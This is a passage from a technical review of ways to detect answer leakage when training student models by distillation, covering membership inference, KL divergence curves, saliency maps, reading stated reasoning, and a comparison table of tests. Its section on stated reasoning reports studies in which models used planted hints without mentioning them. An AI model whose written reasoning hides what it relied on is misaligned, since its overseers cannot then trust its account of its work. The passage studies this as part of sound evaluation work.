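When the researchers ran the attack on a reference model instead of the student, the AUROC stayed between 0.490 and 0.533, so the attack was not simply detecting a difference between the two sets of problems. But an AUROC of 0.699 is far too low to show reliably whether a particular problem was in the training data. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of new problems, the attack detected 15% of the training problems after 100 steps of self-distillation.

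The result shows that training left a trace specific to these problems, but not that the student copied their answers. A student that had properly learned to solve a problem would also respond to it differently. All 15 students in the main experiments scored higher on a relevant benchmark after training. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 47.5 to 52.5 on AIME 2024, although the attack on it reached an AUROC of 0.916.

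Both teachers saw the solutions, so the two columns also don't compare training with and without a leak. To measure the leak's effect, a researcher would have to train another student on the same problems with a teacher that had not seen the solutions, and check how much of the signal remained.

A student can also copy without leaving this kind of trace. If thousands of training chains state the answer early, the student can pick up the habit without remembering any particular chain. Lu and colleagues reduced the attack to chance in mathematics (0.490) with differentially private training, which limits how much each example can influence the model and adds noise. There is no reason to expect such training to remove a habit that all the examples share.

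Repetition also matters. At the batch size of 32 in the main mathematics experiments, 100 steps cover 512 problems about six times. Yang and colleagues' student saw most problems at most once, so the closest comparison is step 25, after about one and a half passes, when the AUROC under self-distillation was only 0.594. Memorised solutions are therefore still a weak explanation for the leakage Yang and colleagues saw.

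The attack takes a lot of compute because it needs reference models trained in the same way as the student. Simpler measurements were barely better than chance. The student's loss on the reference solution gave an AUROC of 0.516. Comparing the student with its own untrained version gave 0.513, whereas comparing it with the average of the trained reference models gave 0.853.

### Smooth training curves

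Li and colleagues found that the statistics developers already record during training, such as the loss and the KL divergence between teacher and student, are poor predictors of how accurate the student will be. The table shows five of the ten models they trained by self-distillation on responses of up to 1,024 tokens.

| Model | KL, first 10 steps | KL, last 10 steps | Change in accuracy (points) |
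|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.142 | 0.336 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.137 | 0.329 | −4.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.120 | 0.151 | +1.3 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 0.077 | 0.054 | −0.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 0.098 | 0.243 | −11.3 |

The first two models had almost the same KL as each other at the start and end of training, but one improved and the other got worse. Across all ten models, the correlation between the starting KL and the change in accuracy is about −0.1. The rise in KL during training correlates slightly better with the change in accuracy, at about −0.6, but this shrinks to −0.2 when the responses are limited to 256 tokens. With ten models, neither of these last two figures is clearly different from zero.

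Yang and colleagues treated a KL divergence that stops falling as a sign of the irreducible gap. They may be right, but a plateau doesn't show that the student is getting worse. Four of Li and colleagues' ten students improved, and the KL rose for three of those four.

A simultaneous rise in entropy and gradient size was a warning sign of complete breakdown. Li and colleagues saw this when they applied self-distillation to a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the model's mathematics score fell from 33.7 to 3.5. Other students lost accuracy gradually while their training curves looked stable.

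Developers should track the student's accuracy on new problems from the first training steps, because it can peak early. They should also test with a generous token limit, because a short one can hide the harm from copying.

### Saliency maps and stated reasoning

A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that most influenced a model's output, may not reveal a leak that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation on image models they had trained to rely on planted artefacts. All three were ineffective when the user did not know which artefact to look for, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some maps also pointed to an artefact in models that did not rely on it.

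Such maps work especially poorly for the copycat problem, because a policy that works out its previous action from two camera frames may use the road, the kerb and the other cars, which a good driver also looks at. A map can still suggest an input to randomise, but it can't replace the test. The 2022 study covered image models, so its results may not apply to newer ways of examining a network's internal features.

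Reading a language model's reasoning can similarly fail to show what the model relied on. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The researchers could tell that the models had used the hints only by comparing the models' answers with and without them, which is a replacement test.

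In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, later gave models hints too complex to use without written working. The models' reasoning then usually revealed that they had used the hint. This suggests that reading a model's reasoning can expose copying from complicated leaks, but is less likely to expose copying of a bare final answer, which a model can use without writing anything down.

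If the answers leaked through the teacher, even an honest student may be unable to report the leak, because its own prompt contains no hint and it has no record of the teacher's input.

### How the tests compare

The first six rows of the table check the training data, and the rest need a trained student.

| Test | What it has caught | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering for correct answers | Wrong answers | Reference answers | Any leak that leads to a correct answer |
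| Records of what was available and when | Leaks in four of 12 civil-war prediction papers | Dated data and saved prompts | How much harm a leak will do |
| Predicting the label from one input | Traces of the label in language-inference data | A suspect input and someone to judge whether it is legitimate | Leaks that appear only when inputs are combined |
| Comparing answer-first rates | Early answers in answer-conditioned chains | Chains for the same problems with and without the answer | Answers that guide the reasoning but appear late |
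| Searching for copied text | Fragments of reference programs | The reference text | Reworded copies |
| Phrase lists and model judges | Open references to hidden criteria | Human checks and planted leaks to measure errors | Hidden content used without a mention |
| Changing the suspect input | Reliance on the Pong score and on earlier camera frames | A suspect input, and preferably a second student | Leaks that nobody suspects |
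| Retraining with a different teacher prompt | Harm from showing the teacher the solution | At least one more training run | Which part of the solution did the harm |
| Comparing held-out error with closed-loop results | Harm from past positions in a driving policy | A safe place for the student to act | The cause of a gap, and shortcuts that work in the test |
| Predicting the next action from past ones | Repetition in six simulated robots | Recorded actions from the student and the expert | Leaks other than past actions |
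| Counting references in student output | Mentions of an unseen solution | Many responses and a count from before training | Copying that leaves no telltale words |
| Membership inference | Training on particular problems | Several reference models trained in the same way | Habits shared by all examples, and whether any copying took place |
| KL divergence and training curves | Complete breakdown | Statistics that training already produces | Gradual loss of accuracy |
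| Saliency maps | Little, when the artefact was unknown | Access to the network and a person to read the maps | Faint or widely spread traces |
| Reading the stated reasoning | Some uses of hints, mainly complex ones | Readable reasoning and a comparison without the hint | Simple hints, and anything only the teacher saw |
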